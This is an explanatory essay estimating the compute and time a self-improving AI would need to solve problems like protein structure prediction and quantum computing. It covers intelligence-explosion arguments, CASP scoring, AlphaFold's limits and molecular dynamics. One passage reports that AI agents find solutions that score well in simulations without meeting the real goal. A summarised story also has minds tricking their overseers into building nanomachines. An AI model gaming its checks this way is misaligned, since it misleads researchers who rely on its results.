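# How much compute and time a self-improving AI would need to solve hard scientific problems

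## What the question asks and where it comes from

A self-improving AI is an AI system that does the research needed to improve its own software or build better successors. No system yet does this without people, though AI companies have handed a growing part of the work to AI. Forecasters often add that once such a system exists, the hard problems of science will soon be solved. Whether that follows depends on how much computation and calendar time the system would still need to solve a given problem. Two examples are predicting the shape of a protein, which an AI system has largely achieved, and building a useful quantum computer, which nobody has done.

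The question has become practical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on its own research and development. According to the report, AI systems did 1% of that work on their own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. Chan and his 21 colleagues think AI progress could accelerate until years of advances arrive within months. They also allow that even AI systems better than humans at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Fast progress in AI therefore does not by itself produce fast progress in science, and an estimate has to explain how one would lead to the other.

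### From Good's machine to protein folding

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". They would teach the last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper one. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in science", with progress far faster than any science had ever seen. Machines would take on the most difficult problems, and medicine would make major advances every month. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

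The better-known version came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, according to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

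Both dates passed without such a machine, which counts against Good's timing but not his reasoning. His reasoning covers only design, though, which is mental work, and not the time needed to manufacture, grow or measure anything afterward. An editor of the 1962 volume added a bracketed note to Good's essay saying that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress. The editor's example, psychical research, is an odd choice today, but the general point still holds.

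Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, applied Good's idea to protein folding. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he warned against confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of an AI once built. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which took physicists years to build, but once it ran, events inside it happened on the timescale of nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky has since written that he was on record as early as 2008 as expecting superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) to solve protein folding, and that some people doubted at the time that it could be solved. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program from Google DeepMind that was far from a superintelligence, was predicting protein shapes accurately by 2020.

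His short story *That Alien Message*, also from 2008, puts numbers on the gap between thinking time and time in the outside world. Humanity turns out to be living inside a computer simulation run by much slower aliens. The humans solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding in about a century, then trick an alien into mixing vials that arrive by post. From first conversation to working nanomachines, the plot lasts half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. At that ratio, about 60 billion to one, a century of human thought takes roughly a twentieth of a second outside. Presumably most of the three days is spent waiting for alien laboratories and the post. A story is not evidence about real science, but even a writer so confident in fast minds had the plan take days.

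### Proteins and qubits

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their order is the protein's sequence, which biologists write as a string of letters. DNA encodes the sequence, and the cell assembles the protein as a straight chain that then folds up (The Roots of Progress, *What is the “protein folding problem”?*). The folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Nearly all drugs work by binding to proteins, for instance by fitting into a pocket in the molecule (McDonough 2024, *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*).

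Reading a protein's sequence is now easy, and databases hold billions of sequences, but finding a protein's shape in the laboratory is slow. The classic method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the angles at which they scatter. The molecular biologist John Kendrew and his colleagues produced the first three-dimensional model of a protein in 1958, after more than two decades of work, and McDonough reports that a single protein still typically takes weeks to months. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence instead. Protein folding, strictly, is the physical process by which the chain reaches its shape, and a program can predict the shape without explaining how the chain reaches it.

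A qubit is the quantum counterpart of an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1. It is a physical device, such as a single trapped ion or a small superconducting circuit, whose state can combine 0 and 1. Two numbers called amplitudes, α and β, describe the combination, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Fully describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is why even modest quantum computers are hard to simulate on ordinary ones. A quantum algorithm manipulates the amplitudes so that those for wrong answers cancel and those for right answers grow.

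Noise from heat, stray electromagnetic fields and slightly mistimed control pulses ruins this by shifting the amplitudes. Worse, any disturbance that carries information out of the qubit acts like an unplanned measurement and destroys the combination. If each operation fails one time in a thousand, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 operations about once in 22,000 attempts. Many of the calculations that people want from quantum computers need millions of operations or far more. Engineers therefore use quantum error correction, in which they encode one reliable unit, a logical qubit, in many noisy physical qubits and check these repeatedly to find and undo errors. The need for this correction is a large part of why a useful machine is so hard to build.

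### Computation, serial and parallel

The unit of computation in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. Training compute is the total FLOP used to fit a model to data, and inference compute is the FLOP used afterwards to run it. Inference compute can grow very large, because a model can reason at length before it answers or make many attempts at the same question. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that leading models are using more and more computation in these ways. Running many copies of the model at once increases inference compute further.

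The amount of compute needed to solve a scientific problem isn't fixed, because a better method can replace a great deal of brute calculation. Yudkowsky made a related point about building AI in a 2008 chapter. He suggested thinking in terms of the minimum understanding required, which falls as hardware improves, rather than the minimum hardware. His extreme case is natural selection, which produced intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding.

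How long a calculation takes depends on how well it can be split among chips. Suppose a job needs 10²⁴ FLOP and one chip delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A single chip would need about 32 years. Ten thousand chips would need 28 hours if the job split perfectly among them, which real jobs seldom do. Work that can be split this way is called parallel. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra chips or workers cannot shorten it. In 1965, Good expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still concluded that his machine would have to be "ultraparallel".

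Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. Such companies now employ thousands of people. But a million researchers may duplicate one another's work, and they would all have to wait for the same training run, which can take three months or more.

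### The four parts of an estimate

A baker developing a rye loaf shows the difficulty on a small scale. Each attempt takes two hours of thought and note-taking and 22 hours of fermenting, baking and cooling, so ten attempts in a row take ten days. If the baker could think a thousand times faster, the 20 hours of thought would shrink to 72 seconds, but the project would still take a little over nine days. The speed-up factor, the old duration divided by the new one, would be only 1.09.

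Other changes would help the baker more, even though the dough would rise no faster. Baking five loaves at a time would cut ten rounds to two, though the baker could then learn from the results only once, between the two rounds. An experienced colleague's notebook might make half the attempts unnecessary. Better judgement about what to try next might bring success on the fourth loaf. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI development, where less effort in one stage can raise productivity without shortening the whole cycle. Speed on single tasks is therefore a poor guide to overall progress.

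For a scientific problem, a first rough estimate of the calendar time *T* is

T ≈ C/R + D + n × t

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *R* is the rate at which the available chips perform it, and *D* is the time needed to gather data that nobody yet has. In the last term, *n* is the number of rounds of experiments that must be run one after another, and *t* is the length of each round. If any of the stages overlap, the true time is shorter than this sum.

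Existing data add no calendar time beyond the work of preparing them, so *D* can be almost zero, but it can also make up most of the total. Its size depends largely on where the feedback comes from. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate attempts and learn from quick automatic checks, and Chan and colleagues expect AI research itself to offer similar feedback. They suggest that progress in biology may have to rely more on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

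Greater intelligence reduces the experimental term mainly by lowering *n*, because a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and needs fewer of them. The duration *t* is harder to shorten, because cells grow and factories make parts at rates that thinking changes only indirectly, through better instruments or different methods. *From AGI to ASI* counts the manufacture of better AI chips among the physical processes that nobody can speed up arbitrarily.

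The fourth quantity is the AI's rate of improvement, which has no separate term because it changes the other quantities while the project runs. A more capable system may find an algorithm that lowers *C*, or a plan that lowers *n*. The rate depends on how much each cycle of improvement adds and how long the cycle takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Enrico Fermi's 1942 nuclear pile, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged with a delay of about ten seconds. If it had not depended on those delayed neutrons, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second.

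AI can use improved software almost immediately, while improved hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. This difference explains the interest in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI makes accelerating progress by improving its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes disagreement among experts about whether self-improvement would be that fast. The speed of self-improvement also matters more for some problems than for others. If an AI's approach to a problem requires ten years of experiments, doubling its intelligence every month will not remove that requirement unless it finds another approach.

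### Why these two problems

Protein structure prediction and quantum computing differ in which term is large. For proteins, biologists had collected most of the data long before any AI system used it. The Protein Data Bank has collected experimentally determined structures since 1971, and McDonough puts the number of proteins mapped in laboratories at around 200,000. Each pairs a sequence with its shape. At one month each, that is nearly 17,000 years of laboratory time, which many groups working in parallel fitted into a few decades. AlphaFold's developers could therefore treat the problem largely as one of computation, and they could check their predictions against shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published.

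There is no comparable archive of large, working quantum computers because none has been built. An AI might propose an excellent design, but engineers would still have to fabricate the device, run it, find out what errors it makes and build the next one. Protein structure prediction didn't require this work, because a correct prediction of a protein's shape from its sequence was itself what the biologist wanted. The protein record can be used to test any method of estimating, since the outcome is known. But applying its speed directly to quantum hardware would be misleading, because the hardware experiments still have to be done.

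## Deciding what counts as solving the problem

Forecasters can use the formula T ≈ C/R + D + n × t only after deciding what the project must deliver. For example, AlphaFold 2 can predict the shape of a protein involved in a disease in seconds, as McDonough describes. Bringing a drug that acts on that protein to market commonly takes ten years or more, because the candidate has to pass laboratory tests, animal studies and trials in patients. A forecaster could call either result "solving" the protein, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of ten million or more.

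### Six endpoints for proteins

The endpoints below run roughly from the least work outside the computer to the most.

| Endpoint | What would count as success | Work outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Static shape of one natural chain | The prediction matches a laboratory structure to within experimental error | One laboratory structure, as a check |
| Complexes with other molecules | The same match for several molecules bound together | Laboratory structures of complexes, for checking and for training |
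| Alternative shapes and motion | Every main shape, and how much time the protein spends in each | Measurements of rare and short-lived shapes |
| Folding pathway | The steps by which the chain folds, and their speed | Experiments that follow the chain as it folds |
| A designed protein that works | A new protein does a job that its designer specified in advance | Making and testing candidates, often in several rounds |
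| An approved drug | A regulator accepts the evidence from patients | Safety studies and clinical trials |

A project doesn't have to pass through them in order. Chemists developed many drugs without knowing the shape of the protein involved, and AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without following the folding pathway. Still, further down the table, laboratory work generally takes a larger share of the total time, so faster thinking saves a smaller share.

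### How CASP scores a prediction

*How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) mentions researchers at Johns Hopkins who claimed in the 1990s, before AlphaFold, to have largely solved protein structure prediction. Since 1994 the field has had a fairer way to judge such claims, a blind test called CASP, held every two years. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined, or soon will, but have not made public. They release only the sequences. Research teams typically have three weeks to submit a predicted structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

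The main score is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test Total Score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart the matching alpha carbons are, one central carbon atom for each amino acid. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre; two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 Å apart. If P₁ is the percentage of alpha carbons within 1 Å of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

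GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction places 70 of them within 1 Å of their correct positions, 92 within 2 Å, 98 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its score is the average of these percentages, 90, even though 30 amino acids are more than 1 Å off. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* also describes a stricter version, GDT_HA, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 40 of the amino acids were within 0.5 Å, the same prediction would have a GDT_HA score of only 75.

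The organisers treated a score of about 90 as comparable to experiment for two reasons. Laboratory structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would be very unlikely to score 100. And in earlier rounds, the trend in the best scores had reached only about 90 even for the easiest proteins, those with close relatives of known structure. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 passed 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. The trend for the easiest proteins also rose to about 95 that year, which suggests that the older methods were partly responsible for the earlier limit. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds structure-prediction models, put the threshold for experimental accuracy at 95 in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*.

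Lowering the cutoff score from 90 to 80 greatly increases the number of proteins that count as solved. Among the hardest proteins of 2020, those with no detectable relative of known structure, about 30% of the best predictions scored above 90, but 75% scored at least 80. A score of 90 corresponds to an average error of roughly 1.5 Å, and 80 to roughly 2.5 Å.

The laboratory structure is not always a better guide than the prediction to a protein's natural shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a check of seven proteins whose best predictions disagreed with the crystal structure in small regions. Of the 105 amino acids involved, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably affected their position. In those regions, the prediction may be closer to the protein's shape in a living cell.

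CASP now also tests several of the harder endpoints. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round. Predictions of single chains had barely improved since 2022, probably because most were already as close to experiment as experimental error allows. For protein complexes, the typical score for contacts between the parts was about 0.8 out of 1, which the organisers think is still short of experimental accuracy.

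The results for small, drug-like molecules bound to proteins depend heavily on the threshold for success. Modellers usually count a prediction as a success if the average error in the molecule's position is below 2.5 Å. The organisers doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and suggest 1 Å. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version that also handles such molecules, had a median error just over 1 Å, so only about half of its predictions would meet the stricter threshold. Predictions of how tightly each molecule binds, which a drug designer also needs, were much worse, and did not improve even when the organisers provided the experimental structures.

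### Whether AlphaFold solved protein folding

In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, said the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins", a qualification missing from the headline. AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 had solved static structure prediction but added, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that the matter "comes down to one's definition of what the word “solution” really means".

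Part of the dispute is about which question must be answered for the problem to count as solved. McDonough divides the protein-folding problem into three questions: which physical forces fold the chain, how it folds so quickly, and whether anyone can predict the folded structure from the sequence. AlphaFold answered only the last. The network's internal steps also don't seem to follow the physical ones. Researchers found that during training, OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, first produced one-dimensional views of folded proteins, then two- and three-dimensional ones, which is not how real chains fold.

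Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 uses more than the protein's own sequence. It first searches databases for related sequences, often the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to be offset by a change in the other. The network uses these patterns to predict which parts of the chain lie close together.

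This matters little for predicting the shape of a natural protein, since databases usually contain plenty of its relatives. It matters more for a newly designed protein, which may have none. It probably also explains the trouble with predicting the structure of antibodies attached to their targets, since the two molecules have no shared evolutionary history for the network to use. In CASP's 2024 round, predictions were poor for three of the eight such complexes.

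General-purpose AI systems also seem to depend on databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures within a fixed time. According to an AI-written summary of the paper, the agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

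### Tests on shapes missing from the training data

A more serious worry is that the network may sometimes recall a shape from its training data rather than work it out. Recall cannot fully explain its success on ordinary single shapes, because CASP's targets were unpublished. Nielsen also describes an experiment in which OpenFold's developers removed 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data and retrained the network. It still performed about as well as the first AlphaFold, from 2018.

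Proteins that take more than one shape are a harder test, because AlphaFold 2's training data included nearly all the known examples. Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, therefore trained a similar network, CFold, from scratch. They grouped the single-chain structures in the Protein Data Bank by shape and looked for identical sequences that appeared in more than one group. They trained CFold on one shape of each such protein and kept the others for testing. They compared shapes using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. Two shapes counted as different if their scores differed by more than 0.2, and a prediction succeeded if it scored above 0.8.

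CFold predicted 81 of 155 unseen shapes (52%). It succeeded in 78 of the 138 cases where the change of shape was moderate (57%), which leaves 3 successes among the 17 larger changes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) quotes the 57% without saying that it covers only moderate changes.

Even the 52% figure calls for caution. The researchers began with 244 held-out shapes but tested only the proteins whose general fold CFold could already predict. They generated about 100 structures for each protein and counted the best match. CFold's confidence score was a poor guide to which shape was right, so a biologist who did not already know the answer could not have picked out that match.

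Fold-switching proteins change more drastically. A stretch of chain that coils into helices in one state may form flat sheets in another. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 92 of these proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. Most or all of the 92 had probably been in the training data. The researchers generated more than 280,000 structures, which captured both shapes of only 32 proteins, or 35%. For seven proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 further attempts gave one success.

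They also found direct signs of recall. When they gave a version of AlphaFold 2 one fragment of a bacterial protein called RfaH, with no related sequences, all 25 predictions showed helices. In the laboratory, the isolated fragment folds into sheets. It forms helices as part of the whole protein, whose structure was probably in the training data.

*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by running CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 2 had predicted both shapes for all but one of them. CFold has the same design, but its training data lacked seven of the eight alternative shapes. In 1,300 to 4,300 attempts per protein, it found one of those seven with high confidence at a lenient TM-score threshold of 0.6, and none at Bryant and Noé's threshold of 0.8.

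CFold's smaller training set might explain some of the gap, but Schafer and Porter think this is unlikely because networks of this design do nearly as well when trained on far fewer structures than CFold was. Retraining AlphaFold 2 with only these alternative shapes removed from its training data would settle the question, but it would take a lot of computation.

Other researchers dispute how much of this is memory. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that small groups of related sequences carry evolutionary evidence for each shape. When they scrambled that evidence, AlphaFold 2 predicted the right shapes less often. Lee and Porter reply that the network still needs to have been trained on the shape. They gave CFold the same 12 groups of sequences, and none of the 1,200 structures it produced matched experiment. Both findings could be true if the evidence is strong enough to help the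 network recall a shape but too weak to help it build a new one.

Lauren Porter is an author of all three fold-switching papers described here, so they are not independent. But CASP's assessors reached a similar view. They judged five of the ten targets with several distinct shapes in the 2024 round to be partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate.

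An estimate for this endpoint therefore can't assume that more computation will be enough. Half a million attempts at fold-switching proteins had little success, and Bryant and Noé saw no significant gain from extra sampling for the proteins they tested. A self-improving AI would need a better method or new measurements of alternative shapes. New measurements would make *D*, the time for gathering data, large again.

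### Four endpoints for quantum computing

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers far faster than any known method on ordinary computers. Much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard. More than thirty years later, no quantum computer can run the algorithm on numbers as large as those used in encryption. Whether quantum factoring counts as solved depends on whether a solution requires only the algorithm or also a machine that can run it on numbers that large.

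Proving a theorem about what quantum computers can do doesn't require building one. Mathematicians can check the proof, or someone can write it in a suitable formal language for a program to check. Both *D* and the experimental term are then close to zero, and a fast AI that found the right idea could plausibly finish in days.

Finding a better error-correcting code or decoder (the classical program that infers which errors have occurred) is also mainly a computational problem. Quantum computers are generally hard to simulate, but ordinary computers can efficiently simulate the standard circuits for checking errors because these use a restricted set of operations. A researcher can therefore set a precise target, such as the same logical error rate with half as many physical qubits, and test a design in simulation. The result is only as reliable as the assumed noise, and real devices have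 errors that simple simulations leave out, such as a cosmic ray disturbing many qubits at once. The decoder also has to keep up with the machine, which for superconducting qubits means processing a new set of checks about every microsecond.

Making one long-lived logical qubit requires a physical chip, which engineers have to build, cool and tune before measuring how often the encoded information goes wrong. A common target is a logical qubit that outlasts the best physical qubit on its chip, and Google's researchers reported reaching it in 2024. That is far easier than running a long calculation. If a logical qubit failed once in a million steps, a calculation of ten billion steps would have about 10,000 errors. An even chance of finishing without an error would require a rate of about one error in 14 billion steps. The calculation would also need many logical qubits that can operate on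 one another, which isn't tested by measuring how long a single qubit stores its state.

The last endpoint is a machine that runs a useful algorithm. For factoring, a sensible target is a 2,048-bit number (about 617 digits), a size commonly used for encryption. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. The target should specify the size, because researchers factored 15 on a small quantum device in 2001. The factors should also be unknown beforehand, because some later demonstrations used the known answer to simplify the circuit. A chemist might instead choose to calculate the energy of a molecule too complex for ordinary computers. That result would be harder to check and might require a laboratory measurement.

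### A checklist for fixing an endpoint

Before estimating compute or time, a forecaster should write down:

- **A measurable threshold and the cases it covers.** "A GDT_TS above 90 on two-thirds of new single-chain proteins" is usable, but "solves protein folding" isn't. A ranking isn't a threshold either. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team took several first places in CASP's 2026 round, but they give no scores, so the ranks alone do not reveal how close the predictions came to experiment.
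- **A blind test.** The test cases must be absent from the training data, and the system must commit to its answer before anyone compares it with the truth. Picking the best of 100 attempts afterwards measures something easier.
- **Who does the checking, and how.** CASP has independent assessors, while for factoring a laptop is enough. If no agreed test exists, the time needed to develop one belongs in the estimate. *Engaging the Community* describes a CASP group set up to find out whether a critical assessment of predictions of a protein's full range of shapes is even feasible.

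## Estimating the computation when no new experiment is needed

For some problems, the last two terms of T ≈ C/R + D + n × t are close to zero because the data already exist and a computer can do the testing. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, and protein structure prediction came close to meeting both conditions. The estimate then depends on *C*, the amount of computation, and on how much of it must be done in sequence. *C* might be anywhere from a few seconds' work on a laptop to more than all the world's computers could supply, so the first question for a forecaster is whether a computer can reach the answer at all.

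### Levinthal's paradox and NP-hardness

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its folded shape by trying every possible shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, and the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Yet many real proteins of this size fold in less than a second, a discrepancy known as Levinthal's paradox.

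Levinthal concluded that the chain does not search at random. If each amino acid could settle into its correct position independently of the others, the chain would need at most 300 trials instead of 3¹⁰⁰. Real amino acids affect one another, but Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated in 1992 that a modest energy penalty for each wrong position would cut the search to a realistic time. So the number of possible answers is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to find the right one. Multiplying the number of shapes by the computation needed to check each one only gives the total for trying every shape, which is the worst method.

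Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the size of its input, gives a more formal reason for pessimism. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional version. In these models the amino acids are beads on a grid, and each bead either attracts or repels water. The best fold brings the most water-repelling beads into contact.

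Both proofs concern the worst case. They show that no fast method can find the best fold for every possible string of beads, unless all those other problems are easy too. Berger and Leighton's proof relies on strings constructed to encode another hard problem, packing items into bins, and there is no reason to expect a cell to make proteins like that. A chain whose best shape was so hard to find would also make a poor protein, because it would often get stuck in a worse shape, and natural selection would tend to remove it.

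The proofs also don't rule out methods that get close to the best fold, which is often all a biologist needs. In any case, the time a natural protein takes to fold limits how much computation is needed to find its shape. If a protein folds in a millisecond, an accurate simulation of its atoms over that millisecond would arrive at the folded shape.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky has argued several times that AI's success with proteins was predictable. Proteins fold reliably, and evolution has repeatedly found ones that work. If every small change to a sequence produced an unrelated shape, evolution could hardly have improved proteins by small changes. The relation between sequence and shape must therefore be regular enough for a machine to learn, given enough data and computation. By his own account, he argued in 2008 only that a superintelligence could solve proteins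 chosen for their unusually predictable folding. AlphaFold 2 went further by predicting the structures of natural proteins.

A published critique agrees that AlphaFold's success was unsurprising but rejects this explanation. Evolution had billions of years and an astronomical number of organisms working in parallel, so its success puts no useful limit on how much computation a problem needs. Natural proteins also occupy a tiny, repetitive part of the space of possible sequences, with perhaps a few thousand families of folds. The critique argues that AlphaFold succeeded because it had a large sample from this small region, and that any program specialised to the region is bound to fail outside it.

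The critique is right that evolution never had to predict a shape. A cell makes the protein and natural selection tests it, which is an experiment. Evolution therefore shows that trial and error can find working sequences, but not how many examples a learning program needs. The roughly 200,000 structures that laboratories had determined could have been too few. Reliable folding does show that a short physical process leads from the sequence to the shape, so there is something regular to learn.

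But "bound to fail" is too strong. Protein designers routinely run AlphaFold 2 on invented sequences with no natural relatives to decide which ones are worth making, and its predictions are often accurate, though designed proteins tend to be unusually regular. OpenFold also did fairly well when most classes of shape were left out of its training data. The fold-switching proteins are better evidence for the critique, because the networks mostly missed the shapes they had not seen. NP-hardness implies only that any fast method will fail on some sequences, and most random sequences probably have no single stable shape to predict.

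### Simulating the physics

The most direct way to compute a fold is molecular dynamics. A program starts with the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the force on each atom, moves all the atoms forward by a tiny step of time, and repeats. The steps have to be short because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and a program that skipped over the vibrations would soon produce nonsense. Two femtoseconds is a typical step. For a protein that folds in one millisecond, the number of steps is

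10⁻³ s ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ s) = 5 × 10¹¹

If a machine completes each step in one microsecond, the run takes 5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about six days. Each step starts from the positions the previous step produced, so adding chips does not let the machine work on several steps at once.

The FLOP count alone makes the run look much shorter than it is. A small protein and the water around it contain about 25,000 atoms. If each atom interacts with 400 neighbours, there are 5 million pairs, and at 50 FLOP per pair, each step takes 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOP. The whole fold takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, which ten thousand chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could deliver in 13 seconds. The real run would still take six days, because the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another's results. Light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond, and signals through cables and switches are slower.

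For calculations like this one, a forecaster should replace *C/R* with the larger of *C/R* and *S × τ*, where *S* is the number of successive steps and *τ* is the time the fastest available machine takes to finish one step.

Six days is close to what the fastest machines achieve. D. E. Shaw Research builds supercomputers called Anton specifically for molecular dynamics. In 2014 it reported that Anton 2 could simulate 85 microseconds a day for a system of about 23,500 atoms, so a millisecond would take about 12 days. In 2021 it reported about 212 microseconds a day for Anton 3 on a system of similar size, or a millisecond in about five days. At that speed, Anton 3 runs close to a million steps a second, as in the example, with each step slightly longer than two femtoseconds. A single ordinary graphics chip simulates about one microsecond a day on a small system, so a millisecond would take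 nearly three years.

The method works for some proteins. In 2011 the laboratory's researchers reported that 12 small, fast-folding proteins had reached shapes close to the experimental ones in simulations on the first Anton. But a protein that takes a second to fold would take about 16 years to simulate if each step took a microsecond to compute. Folding times are also random, so if a protein takes a millisecond on average, a one-millisecond run has roughly a 37% chance of ending before it folds.

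The calculated forces are approximations too, and a long simulation can end in the wrong shape. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without meeting the real goal. It recommends using simulations to filter candidates before an experiment, but not as a replacement for it.

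A self-improving AI would presumably look for a way to avoid the long sequence of steps. Researchers already run thousands of short simulations in parallel and combine them statistically, an approach popularized by the volunteer-computing project Folding@home. AlphaFold skipped the steps by learning from known structures. The six-day limit therefore applies to one method, and a forecaster who extends it to the whole problem should explain why no other method would work.

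### Searching with a reliable check

Another route is to generate candidate answers and test them until one passes. If each attempt costs *c*, each check costs *k*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is

(c + k) / p

A reliable check that takes little compute keeps *k* low, but *p* can still be extremely small. In Bitcoin mining, computers guess numbers until one gives an output below a set target. Checking a guess takes almost no time, but nobody knows a better method than guessing. Search takes less compute when earlier attempts or general knowledge improve the guesses.

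Two Google DeepMind systems show how this can work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how FunSearch paired programs written by a language model with an automatic evaluator. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line, and found new constructions that gave the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the known bounds. AlphaEvolve applied a similar cycle of code changes and automatic scoring to a wider range of problems. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, which nobody had improved on in that setting for 56 years. Anyone can verify the new procedure by working through the algebra.

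DeBardeleben also tracks a public table with 126 entries, each giving the largest known network for a given maximum number of links per node and maximum number of steps between any two nodes. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 entries. Older updates are incompletely recorded, and DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the increase in updates.

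Checking a proof used to require an expert reader, which made *k* large. Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem people care about.

### What an Erdős problem costs

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom selected 68 of the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, choosing those he considered both significant and difficult. Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave five AI models one attempt at each problem. In each attempt, the model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without internet access, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

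A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution much higher, at roughly $10,000 ($300 divided by the 3% success rate), because failed attempts also cost money.

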